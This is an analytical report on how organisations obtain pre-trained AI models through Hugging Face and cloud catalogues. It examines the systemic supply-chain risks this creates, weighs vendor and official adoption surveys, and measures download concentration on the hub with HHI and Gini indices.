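# Dependence on a few sources of pre-trained AI models, and the systemic risk it carries

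## How companies get pre-trained models

A pre-trained model is an AI model that someone has already trained on large amounts of data, and that other people use as it is or adapt to their own purposes. Most organisations that build products with AI start from one instead of training their own. They get it from a model hub or a cloud model catalogue. A model hub is a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The main one, Hugging Face, holds over 3 million. A cloud model catalogue is a set of models that a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs on its own servers for customers. Because many products draw on the same few sources, a single fault or break-in there might reach all of them. How likely that is, and how bad it would be, depends a good deal on how a model gets from its maker into a product.

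### Weights, and why firms reuse them

A model has an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has and what calculations happen in each. A program can build one from a short configuration file, but Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the numbers inside are random at that point and the output is meaningless. Training adjusts those numbers, of which a large language model has billions, until the output is useful. The weights are the trained numbers, saved in files. If the publisher lets anyone download these files, the model is open-weight. In a hosted model, the provider keeps the files on its own servers and customers use the model over the network.

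*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a conventional code library, whose behaviour people wrote line by line, with a model, whose behaviour comes from learned numbers called weights and may shift unpredictably after retraining. An engineer who doubts a library can read its code, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading seventy billion weights.

Firms reuse weights mostly because producing them is expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually open account of the cost of training a mid-sized model with 32 billion weights: about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the successful run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) also counted the surrounding work and found that the final training runs for the whole Olmo 3 series used about 1.5 million of roughly 13.2 million chip-hours. (The ratio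 is rough because the total mixes two makes of chip.) The largest models cost far more, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 each year.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Training Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights took about 6.4 million chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments. Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours, a little over 1% of that. Some methods need even less computation. In low-rank adaptation, the engineer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), such methods can cut the number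 of weights to train more than a hundredfold, so that one person with one consumer graphics card can adapt a model of 7 billion weights.

Cost is probably only part of the explanation. A large bank could afford $2.75 million, but it would have more trouble hiring the engineers, whom Lu and colleagues describe as extremely scarce. The finished model might also be out of date within months.

### Derivatives

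A derivative is a model made from another model, called its base model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four types of derivative. A fine-tune is the base model after further training. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model. A quantized version is a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware. A merge combines the weights of two or more models.

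These labels help trace which models derive from which, but the record has gaps. The publisher of a derivative names its base model on the model's page, and can leave the field empty or get it wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) also describes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". The student may reproduce the teacher's patterns of behavior without containing any of its weights, and none of the hub's four labels covers that case.

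### The hub route

A program that uses a model from Hugging Face typically contains one line naming a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. The repository's name has the form publisher/model.

The download software first has to match the model's name to a version. Each change to a repository has a 40-character identifier called a commit hash. Unless the programmer asks for a particular version, the software fetches the latest one the publisher has uploaded, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. If the programmer writes the full hash into the program, a practice called pinning, the software fetches that same version every time.

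The files are then downloaded to the company's machine and kept in a cache. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that the software stores each file under a fingerprint of its contents and keeps one folder of links per version, so a file that two versions share is stored only once. Several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and llama.cpp, use the same cache layout. The hub also relies on outside suppliers. According to a programmer's comment in one copy of the download software, Zitnik Lab's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, large files may come from CloudFront, Amazon's delivery network, though newer versions of the software use a different system to transfer files.

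Last, a loading library, usually Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains, turns the files into a running model. It reads the configuration, builds the model with random weights, and replaces them with the trained ones. Some models come with their own code for this step, which is itself a risk. Once loaded, the model runs on the company's hardware and no longer needs the hub.

With the default settings, two servers that run the same program may hold different weights if they first downloaded the model a month apart. If the hub goes down for an hour under these settings, a server that already has the model in memory will keep running, but a new one with an empty cache will not start.

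### The catalogue route

A customer who uses a model through a catalogue never receives its weight files. *Data protection*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how this works in its catalogue, Amazon Bedrock. A developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the developer's software into accounts run by AWS staff. Each developer has one such account per region, a cluster of data centres in one part of the world. The developer cannot access those accounts or see what customers send. The customer's program sends text to an address in the region and receives an answer. If a customer pays to adapt a model, AWS makes a private copy for that customer's use but keeps the files.

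Microsoft offers models in two ways through its catalogue, Foundry. For the best-known models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, customers use a shared service and usually pay for the amount of text they process. For most others, Microsoft puts the weights on machines dedicated to one customer, who pays by the minute. A firm can also buy access directly from a developer, which Lu and colleagues regard as the easiest way to start using a model. The firm needs almost no hardware, but the vendor may raise prices, alter the model or suspend the service without warning.

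The two routes overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Hugging Face (2026) described in July how thousands of models from its hub reach Foundry. Microsoft picks popular ones, checks their licences, screens them for unsafe code, downloads the weights once and stores them in its own cloud. A customer can then run the model without any connection to Hugging Face, so an outage at the hub doesn't affect it. But the weights are still the ones that somebody uploaded to the hub, and any defect that the screening misses comes with them. Microsoft also automatically upgrades the software that runs the models, including in deployments already in use. This delivers security fixes quickly, but it would spread a faulty upgrade just as quickly.

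### One product and its suppliers

Suppose a small company called Marlpit sells a document search tool to law firms. A solicitor types a question, and the tool finds the relevant passages in the firm's files and writes an answer from them. The tool uses two kinds of model. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the tool picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A chatbot model then uses the question and those passages to write the answer. This common design is called retrieval-augmented generation. Lu and colleagues mention a Singaporean public agency that puts 30,000 customer cases a quarter through a version of it.

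Marlpit trained none of its models. A university lab published the embedding model on Hugging Face. The everyday chatbot began as an open-weight model from a large AI company, but the original is too big for Marlpit's rented machine, so the company uses a quantized copy. A volunteer made the copy and published it in a separate repository with a link to the original. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends this arrangement for quantized versions. Marlpit's engineers fetched both models with Hugging Face's download library. Transformers loads the embedding model, and llama.cpp, which can run compressed models on modest hardware, loads the chatbot. Marlpit sends hard questions through Bedrock to a stronger model from a third developer, hosted in the same Amazon region as its rented machine.

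Marlpit's product contains three models and depends on a university lab, two AI companies, a volunteer, a hub, several teams of library programmers and a cloud region. Of these suppliers, Marlpit pays only Amazon. It has no contract with the volunteer and may not know the volunteer's name.

Real projects, at least open-source ones, look much like this. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, whose core functions relied on pre-trained models. Of these projects, 52.6% used several models. Only 21.2% documented their models anywhere outside the code, so anyone checking whether a bad model affected a given project would often have to search the code itself.

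### Channel, model and software

Concentration can occur at three points in such a chain. The first is the hub or catalogue that distributes models. Thousands of unrelated models pass through Hugging Face, and an outage or intrusion there could affect any of them. The second is the model itself, or its publisher. If a hundred products use derivatives of one base model, they may share its flaws even if their developers downloaded the models from different places. The third is the shared software that fetches, loads and runs models, where a single bug can affect models that have nothing else in common.

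Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) reports that over 200,000 GitHub repositories and 3,000 published Python packages depend on the company's download library. Some of those repositories are surely abandoned exercises, so the packages, which other programs build on, are probably a better measure of dependence. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that over 80% of the derivatives it studied used Transformers, a library for loading models.

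A firm can reduce one kind of concentration without reducing the others. If Marlpit moved its embedding model to Foundry, it would change its channel but keep the same publisher. When a developer sells one hosted model through three clouds, customers can choose the channel but all get the same model. Counting suppliers at a single point in the chain therefore tends to make the whole chain look more diverse than it is.

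### What can fail

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Marlpit's embedding model is one, because the tool cannot find passages without it. Different embedding models produce incompatible lists of numbers, so Marlpit would have to reprocess every client's documents with a new model before switching to it.

Either of Marlpit's chatbots can stand in for the other, which reduces the risk from losing one. Yasmin and colleagues call such models interchangeable, and call models that do different jobs complementary. They estimate that 37% of projects with several models have interchangeable ones and 23% have complementary ones. But both of Marlpit's chatbots run in the same cloud region, so an outage there would take down both. This would be a common-cause failure, which the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology,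 defines as the failure, from a single cause, of several items that would otherwise be considered independent. The IEC adds that the possibility of such failures makes backups less effective.

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads so widely that it harms a whole sector or economy by more than the sum of the separate losses. If Marlpit's tool is down for an afternoon, some solicitors have to read their files themselves. If a thousand such companies go down on the same afternoon, that is a common-cause failure, but the total harm may still be only a thousand lost afternoons. It becomes systemic when the losses cause further losses, for example when banks cannot settle payments because the firms they rely on have stopped too.

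Each supplier can also fail Marlpit through a loss of availability, where the model is gone or out of reach, or a loss of integrity, where the model is not what it seems.

| Supplier | Loss of availability | Loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| University lab | It deletes the embedding model | It uploads altered weights under the old name |
| Volunteer repackager | The account disappears | The copy differs from the model it is meant to compress |
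| Hugging Face | New servers cannot download anything | An intruder swaps files |
| Loading library | A new release drops support for the model | A bug garbles the output or lets an attacker in |
| Hosted model's developer | It retires the model | It changes the model's behaviour without notice |
| Cloud region | Search and both chatbots stop | Someone tampers with the stored copy |

Marlpit would notice most of the failures in the middle column within minutes, because the tool would return errors. Those in the right column could go unnoticed for months, because an altered model would still give fluent answers. Marlpit can check downloaded models by comparing their files' fingerprints with those of a version it trusts, but it can only test the hosted model's answers, because it has no access to that model's files.

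A private copy of the files guards against withdrawal, and pinning guards against later tampering, but neither helps if the files were already bad when Marlpit downloaded them. A pinned model also misses any fixes its publisher makes later.

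## How many organisations use shared pre-trained models

How far trouble at one supplier could spread through the economy depends first on how many organisations are in Marlpit's position. The best-known estimate comes from HiddenLayer, an American company that sells security software for AI, which reported in 2025 that 97% of organisations used models from public repositories. That figure is probably about right for the kind of organisation HiddenLayer surveyed, but it is far too high for companies in general, most of which did not use AI at all that year.

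### The HiddenLayer surveys

The 97% figure comes from HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2025), for which the company surveyed 250 IT leaders. *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025* (Pearcy, 2025), a post on HiddenLayer's site, describes them as people responsible for securing or developing AI initiatives. Organisations without AI have nobody in that job, so the survey could not have included them. The 97% is therefore a share of organisations already working on AI, and it cannot be used to estimate how many such organisations there are.

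The previous year's survey suggests how unusual these organisations may be. HiddenLayer (2024) surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders and reported that their companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, far more than Marlpit's three. A few very large companies may have raised the average, or respondents may have counted every small statistical model they had.

The word "repository" is also ambiguous. Pearcy lists Hugging Face, AWS and Azure (Microsoft's cloud) together as platforms from which organisations take pre-trained models, but Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud catalogues, not public hubs. A bank that has never downloaded a model, and only sends text to an OpenAI model on Azure, could truthfully count itself among the 97%. HiddenLayer's announcements give the answer but not the wording of the question, so it is also unclear whether one experiment by one team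 was enough for a yes.

If the question was that broad, 97% is easy to believe, because training a model is expensive. The figure would mean that nearly every organisation with an AI programme uses somebody else's model somewhere, and we could infer very little from it about Hugging Face in particular.

Pearcy adds that the share was up 12% on the year before. This could mean 12 percentage points, from 85%, or a relative rise of 12%, from about 87%. A 12-point rise would be well outside the margin of error, about 6 points, if both surveys had used random samples of the same population. They did not, and HiddenLayer's earlier survey questioned a smaller group with a different mix of jobs, so some of the rise may only reflect the change in respondents.

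The next figure was lower, with HiddenLayer (2026) announcing that 93% of respondents "continue to rely on open repositories for innovation". Each survey had 250 respondents, so chance alone could produce a drop of nearly 4 points, and this is weak evidence of any decline. The wording had also changed. The preceding line of the announcement mentions repositories of both models and code, so some respondents may have had sites like GitHub in mind.

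The size of the 2026 sample is uncertain. HiddenLayer's announcement says the company surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the same report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people who contributed in some other way, but HiddenLayer doesn't explain the difference in either place.

HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells a scanner that checks models before a customer deploys them. People who read that almost everyone uses public models, and that (as Pearcy also reports) only 49% scan them first, are likely buyers. The numbers may still be accurate, but HiddenLayer chose the respondents, the wording and the results to publicise. The same caution applies to its figures on breaches that respondents blamed on repositories.

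### What Orca found on its customers' servers

Another way to measure adoption is to look at what organisations actually run. Orca Security, another security company, scans its customers' cloud accounts for weaknesses, and its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on those scans. They cover the production environments, meaning systems in real use rather than tests, of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike survey results, this data doesn't depend on people's memory or how they interpret a question. The sample is still far from typical, since every organisation in it uses the cloud and pays for a specialist security product.

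Of these organisations, 51.5% had adopted AI to build custom applications. These adopters most resemble Marlpit because they build their own software on top of AI rather than only buying finished tools. Their share is strikingly low for such a technical group.

Orca's clearest figure on shared models is that 50.5% of customers using Microsoft's cloud had adopted Azure OpenAI, up from 39% in its 2024 report. The service exists to run OpenAI's models, so organisations that adopted it almost certainly did so to use a model that someone else trained. The equivalent figures for the other two large clouds (31% of AWS customers for Amazon SageMaker, 32% of Google Cloud customers for Vertex AI) are harder to interpret, because customers also use those services to train their own models.

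Orca also recorded which software packages its customers had installed. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers add to their own. The ones that matter most here are these:

| Package | What it is for | Share of "AI adopters" |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Conventional statistical models, usually trained on a firm's own data | 82.5% |
| openai | Sending requests to hosted models | 80.7% |
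| PyTorch | Building, training and running neural networks | 63.8% |
| transformers | Loading and running pre-trained models | 60.8% |
| huggingface-hub | Downloading from and uploading to Hugging Face | 60.8% |

Orca concludes from the last row that 60.8% of AI adopters "pull artifacts from Hugging Face into production environments", but an installed package doesn't prove this. Installing transformers automatically installs huggingface-hub, which it needs to run, and this is probably why the two have the same share. A team may have installed transformers to run a model that it trained itself or keeps in its own storage. It may also have installed one of the roughly 3,000 other packages that depend on Hugging Face's library, and never used the part that downloads anything. Packages also tend to stay on servers after a project ends. Orca would need records of network traffic or the model files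 themselves to establish that a download took place.

The count also misses some users of the hub. A developer can download weights with a web browser or llama.cpp without installing a Python package. Customers can also use a model that Microsoft has copied from Hugging Face into Foundry without installing any Hugging Face software. So 60.8% could overstate or understate the share that runs models from the hub. An overstatement seems more likely, because packages spread automatically while the other routes take a deliberate choice.

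The openai package is better evidence, because it does little except send requests to a hosted model. Programmers also often use it to reach the many other providers that accept requests in the same format, or to reach an open-weight model on their own servers. It can also be installed as part of other software. Still, a share of 80.7% is hard to explain unless most of these organisations call models that other people trained.

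### Why Orca's percentages cannot be multiplied

Orca reports that 51.5% of organisations build with AI and that 60.8% of AI adopters have Hugging Face's package. The two figures can be multiplied only if the "AI adopters" are the same 51.5%, and they may well not be. If they are, about 31% of all the organisations have the package (51.5% × 60.8%).

Orca bases its package figures on every organisation that runs any of the AI and machine-learning packages it tracks, which it notes includes "incidental" adoption. A retailer that forecasts sales with scikit-learn would qualify even if it had no pre-trained models. Elsewhere in the report, Orca also treats Pillow, a general-purpose image library, as an AI package, and finds vulnerable versions of it at 92.1% of AI adopters. Many ordinary websites use Pillow to resize photographs. The package group could therefore be much larger than 51.5% of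 customers. It could also leave out some organisations that build entirely with cloud services and install none of the packages.

If 80% of Orca's customers ran a tracked package, about 49% of all customers would have the Hugging Face package, instead of 31%. Without knowing how many customers run a tracked package, we can conclude only that the share is at most 60.8%, which it would reach only if they all did.

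Another vendor's figure suggests a smaller share. According to *JFrog report recaps a tumultuous year in supply chain security*, a short summary on the programming site daily.dev, JFrog found in its 2026 report that 41% of enterprises had adopted AI and machine-learning libraries. JFrog sells tools for storing and checking software packages, and the enterprises are presumably its customers, so the two vendors' results may differ because their clients do. The summary is also so brief that it is weak evidence.

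### Official figures for all firms

Surveys by statistical offices are the best evidence of how widely AI has spread, because they try to represent the whole economy, including small firms, and the offices have no product to sell. But the surveys cover AI of every kind, whoever made it, so they don't measure how many organisations use shared pre-trained models.

In the European Union, 19.95% of firms with ten or more workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported in Sky TG24's *Intelligenza artificiale, per ora la usano 2 aziende europee su 10* (2026). Use rose with firm size, from 17% of small firms to 30% of medium-sized firms and 55% of large ones. By country, it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. *Skoro 20 % tvrtki u EU koristi AI*, in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, gives a range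 by industry from 10.8% in construction to 62.5% in information and communication. None of these figures, for any country, size class or industry, is close to the 97% that HiddenLayer published in the same year.

These numbers are going out of date quickly. In Germany, the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, and reached 73% among firms with 250 or more staff, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (November 2026) from Destatis, the national statistical office. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points in a year, and a share of 83% among firms with at least 100 employees. If the EU as a whole gained as many points as Germany, its figure for 2026 would be about 31%. That is a guess, and Germany and Finland both started above the EU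 average.

The American figure is lower than the German one, partly because the US Census Bureau's survey covers only the previous two weeks and includes firms with one to four employees, which the German survey leaves out. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% of US businesses used AI in the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. The Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses at a time from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Willison's chart splits firms into seven size classes and averages the results over six surveys. It shows AI use at 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

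Willison's chart also shows that the reported rate of AI use depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and in September of that year the average was 13% or less in every size class. In November, the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the figure for all businesses was 17.3%. Most of the increase must be due to the new wording, since companies can hardly have changed so much in two months.

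Two other American and international figures are much higher. More than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to businesses. If so, "all businesses" means Ramp's customers, which are probably younger and keener on technology than most businesses. Payment records do have one advantage over survey answers, because a firm rarely pays for a product that nobody there knows about.

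In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. This is nearly twice the official German share and almost three times the official US share. Executives may count staff who occasionally use a chatbot, while people filling in government forms may not. The mix of firms surveyed may also differ.

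The same survey suggests that many firms use AI without depending on it. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A firm like that would barely be affected if its AI supplier failed for a day, whereas Marlpit has nothing to sell without its models. Yotzov and colleagues published these results early in 2026, and some of those firms have surely come to rely on AI more heavily since then. But a large share of the "users" in every survey above probably still depend on it very little.

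### From using AI to using someone else's model

Official surveys seldom ask where a firm's models come from, though the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have asked British financial firms. For other firms, the best evidence is what they use AI for, because some uses are practically impossible without a pre-trained model from outside the firm.

A Destatis survey found that 37% of German firms with ten or more staff use AI, and that 59% of those AI users generate pictures, video or sound with it. That is about 22% of all German firms of that size (59% × 37%). Hardly any of them can have trained such a model themselves, so at least about 22% of firms use somebody else's pre-trained model. The share can be at most 37%, the share that use AI at all.

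The true share is probably nearer the top of that range. Among AI-using firms, 54% analyse written language and 45% use speech recognition. These groups overlap with the first group to an unknown extent, so the percentages can't be added, but firms that use AI only for these tasks will mostly have bought it too. In the EU in 2025, 9.5% of all firms generated images, video or sound with AI, so the same reasoning gives a range of 9.5% to 20%.

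Many of these firms will never have chosen a model. They bought a design program or an accounting package, and its maker added one. They depend on the software company to pick the model and to replace it if it fails, and they may not know which model it is. A few thousand companies like Marlpit could therefore spread a fault in a model to a much larger number of businesses that have never heard of Hugging Face.

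### Hugging Face's own counts

Hugging Face reports that it has 200,000 companies on its platform and that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts. Although 200,000 is a large number for a site aimed at specialists, it is a small fraction of the world's companies. The Census Bureau's panel alone has 1.2 million businesses, all American.

Having a Hugging Face account is a poor measure of dependence. A company may open one to publish its own models, or because a single researcher wanted it, without any of its products relying on the hub. A firm may also depend on Hugging Face and appear in neither count, because anyone can download most public models without an account. The Fortune 500 figure does show that at least 150 very large companies have set up an official presence there. It is close to the 31% that comes from wrongly multiplying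 Orca's numbers, but the match is a coincidence and supports neither figure.

### What the figures support

| Source | Who was asked or observed | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2025 report | 250 IT leaders responsible for AI | Use of models from "public repositories", apparently including AWS and Azure | 97% |
| HiddenLayer, 2026 report | 250 IT and security leaders, or over 500 security professionals | Reliance on "open repositories" | 93% |
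| Orca Security | Over 1,200 cloud customers, spring 2026 | Building custom applications with AI | 51.5% |
| Orca Security | Customers that use Microsoft's cloud | Adoption of Azure OpenAI | 50.5% |
| Orca Security | Customers that run any tracked AI package | huggingface-hub installed | 60.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use of AI by the firm | 69% |
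| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | US businesses, probably Ramp's customers, September 2026 | Payment for an AI product or service | Over 50% |
| Statistics Finland | Finnish enterprises, spring 2026 | Any use of AI | 55% |
| Destatis | German firms with 10 or more staff, 2026 | Any use of AI | 37% |
| Kent Applied, from Census Bureau data | US businesses of all sizes, autumn 2026 | Use of AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
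| Sky TG24, from Eurostat data | EU firms with 10 or more workers, 2025 | Any use of AI | 19.95% |
| Hugging Face | The Fortune 500 | Verified accounts on the hub | Over 30% |

The data indicate that most organisations that build their own software with AI, and quite possibly nearly all, use models that somebody else trained. Among all companies in Germany and the United States, users of shared models were probably still a minority in 2026, though a fast-growing one, and among large firms they may already be the majority. The data do not support the claim that nearly all companies depend on shared models, let alone on Hugging Face.

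## How concentrated downloads are on the model hubs

A fault in a shared model can spread only to systems that use that model or something made from it. Hugging Face's download records are the best evidence of how much organisations' model choices overlap. A few models get most of the downloads, and a vast number get almost none. By most measures, concentration fell between 2021 and 2024 and then began to rise again.

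### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the percentage of all downloads that go to the k most popular models, publishers or countries. It doesn't show how downloads are distributed within the top k or among the rest.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every share. To calculate it, square each share and add up the squares. Suppose a hub has five publishers with 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its downloads:

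HHI = 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.32

Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to large publishers. Here the largest accounts for 0.25 of the HHI of 0.32. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized publishers that would produce the same score, which is about three here.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0, when all shares are equal, to almost 1, when one publisher has nearly everything. It is the average gap between the shares of two publishers picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average share. For these five publishers it is 0.36.

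Now suppose that 95 hobbyists join the hub and upload models that nobody downloads. The top publisher's share is still 50% and the HHI is still 0.32, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.97, even though nobody has become more dependent on the biggest publisher. Hugging Face hosts many such models, so its overall Gini coefficient will be high however downloads are split among the top publishers. The HHI and the top shares better indicate how far one failure could spread.

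### What counts as a download

A model often consists of many files, so the hub counts requests only for certain files in each repository, usually the configuration file. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every such request counts, including a HEAD request, which asks for a file's details without transferring the file. Hugging Face's download library sends a HEAD request when it checks whether a cached copy is still current. A server that restarts twenty times a day can therefore add twenty downloads without fetching any weights. The download figures Hugging Face gives publishers also include repeat requests from the same user.

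Other habits lower the download count. A company that has copied a model into its own storage can run it on a thousand machines without sending the hub another request. Microsoft's customers can do the same with the copies in Foundry. A program that pins a full commit hash and already has the files usually doesn't need to contact the hub, so some of the most careful users barely appear in the count.

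These rules help to explain the strange ranking in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, a newsletter article by Friedman that covers the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the 30 days to 9 July 2026. The top model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact embedding model of the kind that Marlpit uses for search. It had 255.4 million downloads, or almost 100 per second. The only text generator in the top ten was Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small.

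Small models are among the most downloaded partly because they need little compute and run on ordinary hardware, so programmers can build them into almost anything. Many of the most downloaded models are also old, probably because replacing an embedding model is so much work. Automated tests add more downloads, because a tiny model is enough to check that software works. vLLM's tests, for example, download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses for real work.

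Raw download counts can also be a poor guide to how widely models are used. When Stalnaker and colleagues collected their data in 2024, an audio classifier from MIT ranked first with 677 million recent downloads, eight times as many as the runner-up. No model in Friedman's snapshot had close to that many, so most of the traffic must have stopped. A few badly configured programs could probably have generated it. All-time counts are unreliable too. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users discuss all-time counts that went down, which a true running total cannot do.

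With those caveats, Friedman found that the top ten models had 24.8% of the sample's downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. Downloads were very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.78. But no single model dominated them, since the published shares imply an HHI of only 0.01 to 0.02.

### The cleaned record, 2020 to 2025

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of download concentration on the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face, which employs four of the nine authors, gave the team access to internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The team counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

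Cleaning the data greatly reduced the download count. The study covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, while Friedman's 3,000 models had 2.81 billion raw downloads in a single month. The hub has grown since 2025, but that growth can hardly explain so large a gap.

For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, reasoning that much of the traffic to older models comes from outdated software that keeps loading them without any meaningful use. This filter suits a study of what developers are choosing, but it removes too much for a study of dependence, because a search tool that loads the same five-year-old embedding model every morning still relies on it. The unfiltered figures include more of what existing systems need, but also a lot of noise.

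In the filtered data, concentration was highest at the start. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, the top 100 developers had over 90%, and the United States had over 60%. The paper seems to give a 2021 HHI of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but its own shares fit only if those figures are swapped. A country with over 60% of downloads adds more than 0.36 to the index by itself, and a developer HHI of 0.6 would require a single developer to have at least 60% of downloads.

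The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 led to many new small publishers. Thousands of volunteers made adapters for it, often to imitate an artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50%, and concentration fell steeply, especially in early 2024.

Concentration began to rise again in 2025 among models, developers and countries. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, had 14% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. China accounted for 17.1% of those downloads and the United States for 15.8%. The rise started from a low base, however. Longpre and colleagues' figures for the ten leading developers imply an HHI of roughly 0.05 for that year, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size, compared with about three in 2021. The comparison is loose because the 2021 figure may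 credit downloads to developers differently. The leading single model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8% of downloads.

Country shares are harder to interpret. The study assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters but doesn't try to locate individuals, who have 33.8% of the recent downloads. International and online organisations have another 23.8%, so more than half of the recent downloads aren't assigned to any country.

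A longer version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* tests the one-year rule. With a six-month limit, the fall and the later rise are both sharper. With no limit, old embedding models make up much more of the total. The results are biased under any limit because the logs omit models that were no longer public when the team collected the data, even if they were popular in 2022.

### Hugging Face's figures for 2026

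Downloads on Hugging Face are very unevenly distributed. Longpre and colleagues found that 49.6% of them went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the models then on the hub. Each of these was among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gives exactly the same percentage for the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total. This is almost certainly a mistake, as the group that Longpre and colleagues describe is about fourteen times as large.

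The spring report also puts Chinese models' share of downloads over the past year at 41%, more than twice the share in the earlier study. The two figures may be compatible, because excluding individuals and international groups from Longpre and colleagues' data raises China's share to about 40%.

The second review, Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, appeared in August 2026. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives figures for the same period that apparently come from this review. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August. Most models (85.6%) had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

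The spring and summer figures cover groups of very different sizes, so comparing them can't show whether concentration rose. The spring figure is for a top 200, while the summer figure is for 1.5% of 2.96 million repositories, or about 44,000. The summer figure mainly shows that most uploads go unused, like the hobbyists' models in the example above. A group of 44,000 repositories could have nearly all the downloads without any one of them being important.

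The counting methods must also differ. If 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in summer 2026, only about 426,000 had 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier, using stricter rules. Lifetime downloads don't normally fall, and it is unlikely that half of those models left the hub, so the two figures can't be read as a trend.

A community analysis from late 2025, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, found that 50 publisher accounts had 80.22% of the hub's downloads. This figure appears to use raw counts, which include automated traffic. Even so, 50 accounts are few enough that the hub could, for example, check the security of each one.

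### Concentration by ancestry

The developer figures so far all depend on who gets credit when somebody downloads a derivative. An ordinary count credits the derivative's publisher, which for Marlpit's everyday chatbot is the volunteer. Longpre and colleagues also use a second method, which follows the recorded links from each model back through its base models until it reaches one with no known parent, then credits that model's developer. If a model lists several parents, as a merge does, the method follows only the first.

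Crediting downloads to a model's original developer instead of its uploader can greatly change the HHI. Suppose ten volunteers each have 5% of downloads and five companies each have 10%, for an HHI of 0.075. If all ten volunteers were repackaging Qwen models, and Qwen was not one of the five companies, crediting the original developer would give Qwen 50% and raise the HHI to 0.30. This method can also lower the HHI, if one large repackager copies models from many developers.

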